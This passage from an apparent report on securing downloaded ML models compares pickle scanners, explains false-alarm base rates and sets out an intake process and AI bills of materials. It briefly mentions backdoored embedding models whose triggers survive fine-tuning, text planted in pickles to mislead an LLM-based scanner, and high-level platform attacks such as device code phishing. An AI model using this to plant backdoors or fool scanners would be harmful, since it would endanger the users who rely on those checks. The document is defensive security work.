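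| Harmless Lambda layer, in two formats | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| No Lambda layer, in two formats | No issue | No issue | Safe |

ClamAV found no issue in any of the 11 files. Picklescan labelled all of them "not a pickle", including the one that was a pickle with an unusual file extension.

Hugging Face gives each model the most severe label that any scanner assigns. This helped with the first Keras exploit, which only Protect AI caught, using a rule that covers this kind of flaw. But it also meant that two harmless models were labeled "Unsafe". JFrog's report on them described malicious code that wasn't there, although its scanner was supposed to reduce this kind of error.

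The results for the two Skops exploits are more worrying. None of the four scanners supported the format, even though Hugging Face promotes it as secure. Protect AI reported "No issue" instead of that it could not check the file, and Hugging Face displayed this result as "Safe". With a label such as "Not checked", users would have known that the file had not been scanned.

Eleven files are far too few to estimate error rates, and the scanners may have improved since. An embedding model would also rarely come in the Skops format. But a team that relies on the final label has to know which formats the scanners can read, which the label doesn't show.

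### How users respond to "safe"

Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed people who work with models, without telling them that the study was about security. Of the 62 who finished, 53 had loaded or shared models, and the results cover only those 53. Most worked in machine learning or AI, and nine worked mainly in cybersecurity.

The participants rated how comfortable they would be running short code snippets that load a shared model. Two of the snippets used Keras and differed only in whether the `safe_mode` setting was on. Average comfort was 4.5 out of 10 with the setting off and 7.8 with it on. The number of people worried that the model could run arbitrary code fell from 44 to 8, and four of those eight were cybersecurity specialists.

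PyTorch's `weights_only` setting had a smaller effect, from 5.9 to 7.0. The researchers suggest that its less reassuring name may be one reason. Another may be that the setting requires users to get the model's code separately, which they could see as a risk of its own.

Some of the added comfort was justified, because `safe_mode` does block one well-known danger. The survey compared the setting on and off but didn't test it under another name, so the results can't show how much the word "safe" contributed. But the researchers had broken the setting three times. After the third report, Google's security staff told them not to rely on it for that level of protection and said `safe_mode` was "maybe a poor name". The Keras team fixed the flaw anyway.

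Of the 53 respondents, 39 said that using a hub with a built-in scanner, such as Hugging Face, would make them more comfortable loading shared models. The researchers recruited people through social media and direct contact, so the figures may not hold for the whole field. The survey also measured comfort, not behaviour. Still, if most users feel safer because a hub scans its files, wrongly labelling a file "Safe" may do more harm than leaving it unlabelled.

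### Files that a scanner cannot judge

A scanner can look perfect if a test ignores the files it failed to process. Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond F1*, published in August, measured this problem. The title refers to a common score that combines precision, the share of alarms that are real, with recall, the share of malicious files that the scanner catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

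The researchers, who work at eBay, made 170 pickle and PyTorch files and grouped renamed copies together, which left 145 distinct cases. Of these, 70 were malicious, 65 were harmless, and 10 were damaged files that they did not classify. They ran three free scanners on all of them:

| Scanner | Cases with a verdict, of 135 | Malicious cases caught | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelAudit | 135 | 70 of 70 | 60 of 65 |
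| Fickling | 110 | 60 of 60 | 50 of 50 |
| ModelScan | 67 | 22 of 22 | 0 of 45 |

ModelScan correctly classified every case for which it returned a result, so its F1 score was 1. But it returned a result for only 49.6% of the cases and failed to finish scanning 48 of the 70 malicious ones. A company that accepted every file ModelScan didn't flag would have accepted all 48.

ModelAudit and Fickling both caught those 48, so a second scanner is useful as a backup. But all three scanners combined caught nothing that ModelAudit had missed, and they still produced all of its false alarms.

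The false-alarm rates are higher than they would be in practice. The researchers built the harmless files themselves, and many contained unusual objects that could have run code but didn't. A cautious company might want a scanner to flag those files.

### What DITTO adds

Qin, Li and colleagues tried to solve the `getattr` problem in *DITTO* (October 2026) by examining how a file uses a function. Their scanner lets the normal loading library, such as PyTorch, find the pickle inside the model file, so the scanner checks the same data a user would load. It then works through the pickle's instructions, substituting a placeholder for any import, call or change that could be dangerous, and records what the file would have done.

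DITTO next removes the routine steps from that record, which shortens it by 89% on average. A language model then decides whether the remaining steps look like a model being rebuilt or an attack. One malicious file produced 258 steps, and DITTO kept only the two that imported `eval` and ran it on the attacker's code.

The test set had 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. The error rates cover only the files that each scanner managed to process:

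| Scanner | Files processed | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed | F1 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 0.966 | 4.2 seconds |
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.776 | 0.16 seconds |
| Picklescan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.382 | 0.21 seconds |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.147 | 0.25 seconds |

This set was probably harder for the older scanners than ordinary downloads would be. For 706 of the 959 harmless files, Hugging Face had no valid pickle-scan result or had wrongly labeled the file "unsafe". In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) ran picklescan on the 252 harmless models that Kellas and colleagues had collected for PickleBall, and it flagged only 16 (6.3%).

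Fickling's result is the opposite of what its maker, Trail of Bits, reports. In the company's own test, Fickling caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the harmless ones. The results probably differ because the tests used different allowlists. Trail of Bits compiled its list from 3,000 model files, while Qin and colleagues describe a default list with only a few basic Python functions. A team that runs Fickling with the default settings may therefore find it much less useful than Trail of Bits reports.

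DITTO's verdicts depend on the language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano instead of the usual DeepSeek model, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, while with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it classified every file correctly. The 24 were mostly demonstrations that did nothing more harmful than print a message, so the difference in results depends partly on what counts as malicious.

Over three runs with the usual model, DITTO raised 20 false alarms. In seven of them, the language model described harmless behaviour but still called the file malicious. An attacker could also write text into a pickle to mislead the language model. The researchers tried this in a preliminary test and DITTO still caught the attack, but they accept that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed.

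### Why almost every alarm is false

Suppose that one repository in 10,000 is malicious, and that a scanner catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These numbers are invented, but the rate of malicious repositories lies between the rough estimates from earlier hub scans, of one in 2,500 and one in 45,000. For a million repositories, the result would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
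|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms (0.9%) are real. The scanner classifies 99% of all repositories correctly, but someone who investigates an alarm will nearly always find a harmless model.

A higher detection rate hardly helps. Even if the scanner caught all 100 malicious repositories, only 1% of its alarms would be real. If it kept its 90% detection rate but wrongly flagged only one harmless repository in 10,000, 47% of its alarms would be real. For its alarms to be believable, a scanner has to flag harmless repositories about as rarely as malicious ones occur. Even DITTO's false alarm rate of 0.7% would mean roughly 70 false alarms for every real one.

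Published results from Hugging Face look much like the invented example. Ali and Case ran four scanners on 10,000 models uploaded in the spring of 2026. Together the scanners flagged 565 models. The researchers checked the flagged models by hand and confirmed that eight of them, or about one in 71, were malicious.

Real alarms are even rarer among popular files. Qin and colleagues looked at Hugging Face's labels for 8,859 pickle files from repositories with more than 1,000 downloads a month. The labels were "safe" for 5,840 files, "caution" for 2,998 and "unsafe" for 21. The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files and found no malicious behaviour.

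When it announced its partnership with Hugging Face, JFrog (2025) had reported that more than 96% of the models that pickle scanning marked "unsafe" were false alarms. JFrog was promoting its own scanner as the remedy, but these two academic studies support its figure.

### What false alarms do to people

The time spent checking alarms depends on how many models a company tries. If eight engineers each downloaded five models a week, as Gallatin, the machine-learning engineer at Handshake, said he might, they would try 2,000 models in 50 working weeks. With the hypothetical scanner, the security team would get about 20 false alarms a year and a real one every five or six years. If each alarm took an hour to check, the team would spend about 20 hours a year on them, which most companies could manage.

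The larger problem is keeping reviewers attentive. Most people who check these alarms would change jobs before seeing a real one. Those who did see one would have learned by then to expect a harmless model, and might well close the alarm as quickly as the others.

With a noisier scanner, the time spent checking alarms also matters. If all 2,000 models contained pickles and picklescan flagged them at the rate in Qin and colleagues' test, the team would get about 570 false alarms a year, more than two every working day. It would probably have to ignore most of them or turn the scanner off.

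The same alarms delay data scientists. An engineer who wants to compare five models this afternoon and finds two of them blocked has to wait for a security colleague, who will almost certainly approve both. After a few such waits, the engineer may be tempted to download models on a personal computer or ask for an exception. JFrog claims that people already ignore the "suspicious" label. More than 28,000 models carried that label in early 2025, including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month. The claim is plausible, though JFrog gives no measurements of how users behave.

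### The case for scanning anyway

An alarm is still informative. In the invented example, it raises the chance that a repository is malicious from one in 10,000 to one in 112, about a 90-fold increase. That justifies a closer look, especially if the account is new or the file is too small to hold a model. Most of the trouble comes from treating an alarm as proof that the repository is malicious.

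Scanning is also quick and inexpensive. On Ali and Case's machines, the median time per model ranged from 0.06 seconds for Fickling to 2.5 seconds for ModelAudit, and all four scanners are free. ModelScan was much slower in the eBay test, at about 14 seconds, but a manual review might take half a day.

Scanners catch known attacks. Ali and Case found 41 malicious models among 105,000 uploads to Hugging Face, using their own tool, which runs each model and monitors its behavior. ModelAudit caught 93% of the 41, Fickling 80%, picklescan 56% and ModelScan 29%. These percentages exclude any malicious models that the researchers' tool missed. Among 10,000 models, it missed three of the eight malicious ones that the other scanners found.

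Later in 2026 the same tool found the repository antarge/minilm-finetuned, which was presented as a variant of MiniLM, the family that all-MiniLM-L6-v2 belongs to. Someone looking for a small embedding model could easily have chosen it. Loading it started a command shell. The researchers detected it within an hour of its upload, when it already had 126 downloads.

Hugging Face often removes or disables malicious models after outside researchers find them with scanners and report them. It took down the reverse shell posing as Qwen2 within two days of Ali and Case's report. Its own alarms have less effect because they only warn visitors and advise the owner to delete the file. An attacker has no reason to follow that advice, but the warning may deter some visitors.

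Researchers have also shown that attackers can evade scanners, so scanners probably catch careful attackers less often than tests on known attacks suggest. But many attackers are not careful, and a scanner that stops only crude or copied attacks is still worth the few seconds it adds to each download.

Embedding models should be easier to scan than most, because pickled ones need few functions. A company that accepted only the five functions and classes Kellas and colleagues found in sentence-transformers models would get few false alarms, and each alarm would identify a function or class that such a model doesn't normally need.

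## Bringing an embedding model into production with security built in

A scanner takes seconds to run, but someone has to read the result and decide whether the model may process real data. Many companies have never given anyone that job. An intake process assigns it by specifying who does the work, who approves it and what record to keep at each step, from the first request to the model's removal. Official bodies have published long lists of suitable controls, but each company has to turn those lists into a routine.

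### The steps for one model

The ticket team's security engineer could spend part of each week with the data scientists, and the support manager could be responsible for the tickets.

| Step | Who does it | Who approves it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Data scientist | Support manager | The purpose and the data the model will read |
| Choice of model and publisher | Data scientist | Security engineer | The account name, how the team confirmed it, and the licence |
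| Download | Machine-learning engineer | Security engineer, by approving the choice | The commit identifier and a hash of every file |
| Checks | Machine-learning engineer, mostly with automatic tools | Security engineer | Scan results and the class names in the configuration files |
| Quality test | Data scientist | Support manager | The test questions and scores |
| Storage in a registry | Machine-learning engineer | Security engineer, who signs the folder | The signature and an inventory entry |
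| Deployment | Machine-learning engineer | Database administrator | The script's access rights and permitted connections |
| Monitoring | Machine-learning engineer | Security engineer, who sets the alarm rules | Connection logs and daily test results |
| Update | Machine-learning engineer | The same people as for a new model | The old and new versions and the reason |
| Withdrawal | Machine-learning engineer | Support manager | The date and a list of what the team deleted |

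Someone other than the person who wants the model approves it, which restores some of the separation of duties that was lost when the data left the ticket database. The database administrator again decides what the script can read.

*Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)* (2025), OpenSSF's guide to adding security to MLOps, likewise includes a security engineer in all nine stages of a model's life. OpenSSF also recommends approving the choice of model early in development. This is especially useful for embedding models, because a team that switches models later has to recompute every stored vector.

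### Choosing and testing the model

The intended use described in the request determines how careful the team has to be. A model that will read only public help pages needs less scrutiny than one that will read tickets containing passwords.

Reputation is a reasonable way to narrow the choice of publisher. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) is the New Zealand copy of joint guidance that Australia's cyber security agency issued with seven foreign partners in March 2026. The agencies recommend reputable providers but add, "Treat all content sourced from the web as untrusted." So the official all-MiniLM-L6-v2 goes through the same checks as a model from an unknown publisher, though it should pass them faster.

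The engineer downloads the chosen commit to an isolated machine that can reach the hub but holds no tickets or passwords. Nothing on this machine opens the files. The engineer keeps only the files the library needs, which for this model are the safetensors weights and the small configuration and tokenizer files, and deletes the old pickle. The checks can then be short. The engineer runs a scanner, confirms that every class in modules.json belongs to the library, and searches config.json for references to other repositories.

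The quality test needs real tickets, so the team runs it on a separate machine with no internet connection. Any hidden code that the checks missed could read the tickets but not send them anywhere. Until the team approves a model, no machine that runs it should have both real tickets and internet access.

The team tests each model on 200 past questions for which staff know the right ticket, and counts how often the model puts that ticket in its top five. Suppose the official model succeeds on 168 questions (84%) and a stranger's fine-tuned copy on 172 (86%). The models differ on only 24 questions, of which the copy gets 14 right and the official model 10. Chance could easily explain this, since 24 coin tosses give a split at least that uneven more than half the time. The copy's higher score is therefore a poor reason to trust an unknown account.

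A good score is also not evidence that a model is safe. In his Metacast interview, Braun, the head of Noma Security, described a Docker image that wrapped a popular Llama model in a few extra lines of code. The code sent the attacker a copy of all the model's inputs and outputs. Data scientists could not have noticed this from the model's performance, because the original model still produced the outputs.

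An engineer who wants to compare five models this week cannot wait for a full review of each. The security engineer can approve the five publishers together, and the automatic checks take minutes. Only the model the engineer chooses then needs a signature, an inventory entry and a deployment plan.

### Running, updating and removing it

An internal registry is a company's own store of approved model versions. NCSC-NZ and its partners advise organisations to keep one and to verify and test each new version before approving it. MLflow, an open-source tool for tracking experiments and models, can serve as a registry, though a folder with strict permissions may be enough for a single model. The embedding script should be able to read the registry but not write to it. It should also verify the team's signature every time it starts, because a copy on the company's own disk can still be unsafe,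 as the sentence-transformers flaw showed.

In production, the team can run the model in a separate program with no passwords. The main script reads the tickets, sends their text to this program and writes the vectors it returns to the vector database. Code hidden in the model would have access to the text but not to the credentials for the ticket database or the vector database. Setting the environment variable `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1` makes Hugging Face's libraries use only files already on the machine, which prevents accidental downloads. It does not stop malicious code from connecting to the internet, so the team also has to block those connections at the network level.

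Braun doubts that cutting off the internet solves much, because applications need it to fetch packages and models. A notebook does, but a finished ticket search can get both from internal stores. The block also has to cover DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. Braun recalled a compromised version of PyTorch that collected passwords and tokens and sent them out through DNS.

To monitor the model, the program can embed the same 50 sentences every day. The vectors should stay the same, apart from tiny rounding differences, so a larger change means that somebody has replaced the files, software or machine. NCSC-NZ warns that such comparisons are worthless if an attacker can also alter the reference data. Drift alerts signal that a model's inputs or accuracy have changed, and OpenSSF describes an attacker who keeps setting off harmless ones until the staff stop reading them.

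A new version of the model can wait for the full process, but a security fix in the library often can't. The team needs a faster process for security fixes, with the daily sentences and the 200 questions as a quick test. It also needs a way to restore an earlier version if an update breaks the search. OpenSSF advises companies to prevent old, vulnerable versions from being reinstalled, so the registry should mark which old versions are still safe to restore.

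When the team withdraws a model, it removes cached copies, closes the script's accounts and deletes the old vectors. A thief could recover part of the tickets' text from those vectors. The team should keep the inventory entry so that, if someone discovers a year later that the model was malicious, the company can check whether it ever ran that model.

### The inventory entry

Software companies have long kept a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a program. An AI bill of materials adds the models and, ideally, their training data. The two main formats are CycloneDX, from the security nonprofit OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. They hold much the same information under different names:

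| Information | CycloneDX | SPDX 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Which model it is | `name`, `version`, `publisher`, `purl` | `name`, `packageVersion`, `suppliedBy`, `packageUrl` |
| Its exact contents | `hashes` | `verifiedUsing` |
| Its type and training | `modelCard`, with the task, architecture and datasets | `typeOfModel`, `informationAboutTraining` and a `trainedOn` link |
| Known limits | `considerations`, inside the model card | `limitation`, `safetyRiskAssessment` |
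| The model it came from | `pedigree` | A `descendantOf` link |

CycloneDX has had a component type for machine-learning models since 2023. OpenSSF understated this support in August 2025 when it wrote that CycloneDX did not yet cover key parts of machine-learning pipelines, whereas the latest SPDX could record AI-related information. OpenSSF's own reference list mentions CycloneDX's AI bill of materials.

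A shortened CycloneDX entry for the ticket team could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "publisher": "sentence-transformers",
  "name": "all-MiniLM-L6-v2",
  "version": "full commit identifier",
  "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "hash of model.safetensors"}],
  "licenses": [{"license": {"id": "Apache-2.0"}}],
  "pedigree": {"ancestors": [{
    "type": "machine-learning-model",
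    "name": "nreimers/MiniLM-L6-H384-uncased"
  }]},
  "properties": [
    {"name": "company:used-by", "value": "ticket search"},
    {"name": "company:loaded-from", "value": "local folder"},
    {"name": "company:trust-remote-code", "value": "false"}
  ]
}
```

The `properties` at the end are the company's own additions, and they may be the most useful part in an emergency. When NVD published the sentence-transformers flaw on 31 July 2026, the urgent task was to find programs that combined a version below 6.0 with a model in a local folder. The SBOM lists the library's version, and the model's entry records where the program loads the model from. With this information, the security engineer could find the affected programs in minutes, without anyone having to search every script and notebook.

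An inventory is less helpful when the problem is a particular model, because hardly anyone publishes warnings that a program can check against the inventory. Bad models have no shared catalogue, like CVE for software vulnerabilities, that all hubs and tools use. The team itself has to follow security companies' reports and compare the names and hashes with those in its inventory.

### Derived models

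A search by name or hash finds the model a company downloaded but misses models made from it. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) measured how often people build on models with known warnings. The study started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's public database had flagged by January 2026. People had fine-tuned 136 of these into 419 new models, of which the database had flagged only 43.

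The database flags lxyuan/distilbert-student, a text classifier, because its pickle file can run code. The model's name appears 594 times in the code of 449 GitHub repositories. Only four of the 24 models made from it had moved to safetensors, and Hugging Face's scanners had not examined most of the 24.

These numbers measure exposure rather than infection. Protect AI also flags harmless code, and the flagged model mentioned most often was one Hugging Face made for its own software tests. Fine-tuning normally writes a new weights file, so a malicious instruction in the parent model's pickle file would usually run on the fine-tuner's computer but not be copied into the fine-tuned model. Tampered weights and custom Python files are more likely to carry over.

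The count of 419 is probably too low, because Nguyen and colleagues relied on model authors to name the parent model on the hub, and a company's private models would not appear there. If the ticket team fine-tunes all-MiniLM-L6-v2 on its own tickets, the result has a new name and new hashes, and only the `pedigree` field connects it to the original. The inventory should also record which collections of stored vectors the model produced, since they derive from it too.

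### Whether to block public hubs

Some companies avoid all this by blocking Hugging Face for their data scientists. Braun called this the worst response he had seen. The podcast host predicted that people would put models on a thumb drive at home and bring them in, and Braun agreed. He said internal package stores had the same problem, because when a company creates friction, developers look for a way around it.

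The March 2026 guidance instead recommends a registry of specific versions that the organisation has verified, tested and approved. OpenSSF similarly recommends that companies, where practical, use only development tools from trusted and approved sources. An approved list can still include public models, with somebody responsible for each one.

Neither side has measured how often people evade a block or an approved list. Braun sells software that lets data scientists download freely while monitoring for risks, so his view suits his business. His prediction is still believable, because Siddiq and colleagues found users who copied repositories and edited the code to avoid the trust_remote_code setting.

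A company that blocks Hugging Face could still receive a model inside a container image. Nguyen and colleagues found 185 software packages, most of them container images, from projects whose code mentioned a flagged model. The altered Llama model that Braun described also came in a Docker image.

A company can resolve much of the disagreement by treating experiments and production differently. Production servers don't need to contact a public hub, so blocking that access inconveniences nobody once the registry works. The isolated download machine can keep its access to the hub. A model then needs to be on the approved list only before it reads real data. If approval takes weeks rather than hours, people will probably bypass the list.

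### Champions and shared tools

A security champion is a member of an engineering team who spends part of their time on its security and knows whom to ask for help. For the ticket team, this could be the machine-learning engineer who looks after the registry. A champion would know that a colleague is trying five models this week, something the central security team would not know.

There is little evidence that champions work. On the mnemonic security podcast, Gallatin, the machine-learning engineer, praised security colleagues who acted as partners and helped his team build safely. He wanted more education on both sides and wanted security staff to supply tools for safer work. OpenSSF recommends placing a security practitioner in the team, but warns that extra steps can slow development at first and cause resistance. Neither gives figures, and there seems to be no study of whether champions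 make downloaded models safer.

The case for shared tools is better, though indirect. Nguyen and colleagues looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files that used flagged models and found no check of a model's origin or integrity in any of them. They also found 553 places where code loaded a flagged model in a way that could trigger the flaw. In 261 of these, developers had left out or turned off a protection the library offered. Some of the 261 are probably safe because newer versions of PyTorch restrict pickles by default, an example of how a default can protect people who have never thought about the problem.

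The security engineer could therefore write one loading function for the whole company. When a data scientist called it with a model's name, it would fetch the approved version, verify the signature and refuse custom code. Gallatin's colleagues would not need to remember the rules. Many machine-learning libraries already rely on the same few download functions, so Nguyen and colleagues suggest that strengthening those functions could protect users of all these libraries. Only three of the 817 projects in this part of their study used sentence-transformers, so the findings describe model users in general rather than embedding teams.

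### What official advice asks

Most published advice covers both companies that train models and those that only download them. OWASP's 2023 ranked list of machine learning risks includes supply-chain attacks and transfer-learning attacks, in which someone fine-tunes a model that already contains a backdoor.

*Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends assessing risks and tracking provenance from data collection to deployment. Elsewhere, the group tells companies to start with data provenance and model signing, then add monitoring and stronger infrastructure.

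The US National Security Agency (NSA) partnered on the March 2026 guidance, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) did not. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) says the guidance expands an earlier publication. CISA joined the NSA and the FBI in separate advice on protecting AI data, according to Digital Watch's *AI data risks prompt new global cybersecurity guidance*.

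| Body | Main request to a team that only downloads models | Weakness for such a team |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP | Vet models and their suppliers before use | A finished model reveals little about its training |
| OpenSSF | Approve the choice early, verify signatures and scan | It lists the model scanner ModelScan under continuous integration, when a notebook may already have loaded the model |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Track where models and data came from, and use signing | Few publishers on open hubs sign their models |
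| NCSC-NZ, the NSA and partners | Use weights-only formats, approve versions, test them and keep an AI bill of materials | Their advice on removing tampering is too hopeful |
| CISA, the NSA and the FBI | Protect data from poisoning and supply-chain flaws | It concerns the tickets more than the model |

The March 2026 guidance is the most useful starting point for the ticket team because it has a section on finished models. The agencies write that weights-only formats rarely have significant downsides, and this applies well to embedding models. Their suggestion to fine-tune or prune a model to reduce tampering is less convincing, because Xu and colleagues tried both on backdoored embedding models and the triggers kept working.

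The Coalition for Secure AI's order of priorities suits companies that publish or train models. A team that only downloads them can sign its own copies, but it would probably gain more at first from refusing pickle files and listing the models it runs.

### What the law requires

None of this advice is binding. The March 2026 guidance leaves each organisation to decide which measures to apply. A customer can make such measures compulsory for a supplier by writing them into the contract, as the guidance recommends.

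If the tickets contain personal data and EU law applies, the General Data Protection Regulation requires suitable technical and organisational protection. It does not mention embedding models or prescribe a scanner, but a company that had kept records of its checks would find it much easier to show after a leak that it had taken reasonable care.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and hardware that companies put on the EU market. Under the text adopted in 2024, the dates are:

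| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the bodies that assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report actively exploited flaws and severe incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | Most other duties |

A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that a flaw has been exploited. From December 2027 it must also take due care when it uses third-party components, including free ones, and keep an SBOM that covers at least the product's direct dependencies. The Act does not specifically require an AI bill of materials, but a careful review would probably cover a downloaded model inside a product.

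The Act doesn't apply to the ticket team's search tool because it is for the company's own staff. If the company began selling the tool as software for other firms to install, it would become a manufacturer with all these duties. A hobbyist who uploads a free embedding model without any commercial purpose would have none of them, so the company that sells the product has to do the checking.

### Problems outside the intake process

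An intake process examines models, but many of the security problems that developers discuss arise elsewhere. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, an earlier study by the same three researchers, used a trained classifier to find 312,868 security-related discussions on GitHub and Hugging Face. They then read and sorted a sample of 753:

| Part of the system | Problems | Solutions | Solutions per 100 problems |
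|---|---|---|---|
| System and software | 945 | 369 | 39 |
| Outside tools and services | 339 | 289 | 85 |
| Models | 164 | 33 | 20 |
| Data | 77 | 6 | 8 |

The last column is only a rough comparison because one discussion could contain several problems or solutions. It still suggests that developers find model and data problems hard to repair. If the ticket team discovers that its model is faulty, it should expect to replace the model.

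The most common problem was incompatibility between files, libraries and hardware, which appeared in 34.5% of the discussions. The researchers count this as a security issue because it can crash a system. Many security engineers would call it an ordinary bug, so the table overstates how much of the danger lies outside models. Unsafe file loading, which an intake process does address, came up 85 times.

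Other problems in the sample are clearly about security, but a review of the model would miss them. Users of ComfyUI, an image-generation program, had copied a command that opened it to the whole network, and one developer reported more than 1,000 installations exposed to the internet. Many discussions were about outdated packages with known flaws. Attackers also published versions of Ultralytics, an image-recognition library, that installed cryptocurrency miners. A company that checked every model but not the library would still have run the miner.

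In the Ultralytics case, users noticed that the package on PyPI differed from the public code, and they used a GitHub discussion to work out what had happened. Only 320 of the 312,868 discussions, about 0.1%, had a link to a CVE. Many of the rest would never have qualified for one, but the champion should still follow the discussion pages of the few libraries the team depends on, as well as the official lists.

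### Attackers who log in as the data scientist

Approvals and signatures also offer limited protection if an attacker can act as an approved employee. Hawkins and Thompson demonstrated this for IBM's X-Force Red, a team that simulates attacks, in *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*. They examined three commercial platforms where companies train, store and run models, and assumed the attacker already had a valid login.

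The example attack on Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning begins with device code phishing. The attacker starts to log in on their own device and persuades a data scientist to enter the resulting code on Microsoft's genuine website. This gives the attacker an access token in the data scientist's name, which is enough to download the company's models. In the example for BigML, another platform, the attacker finds a key in public source code and uses it to copy private datasets. BigML's keys have no expiry date. In the example for Google's Vertex AI, the attacker breaks into the company network and takes saved tokens from a machine-learning engineer's computer.

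None of these attacks depends on a bad model. If the ticket team kept its test tickets on such a platform, an attacker could copy the tickets even if the team had carefully checked all-MiniLM-L6-v2. An attacker with permission to change stored models could also replace an approved one. The signature check would catch the replacement, unless the stolen login also gave access to the signing key.

The demonstrations don't show how often criminals do this, and IBM sells security services. But stolen passwords are a common way into company systems, and *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, links weak security on these platforms to the pressure to deploy models quickly. *Becoming the Trainer*, a later conference talk by Hawkins, extended the work to Amazon SageMaker and MLflow and covered how to protect notebooks and model registries. The registry the intake process depends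 on is therefore also a target.

Hawkins and Thompson recommend mostly familiar defences: a second login factor, frequent replacement of keys, narrow permissions and audit logs. They also found few public rules for detecting misuse of these platforms, so they released MLOKit, a tool that lets security teams rehearse the attacks. The ticket team's security engineer could use it, or simply copy a test dataset with a data scientist's login and see whether that triggers an alert.
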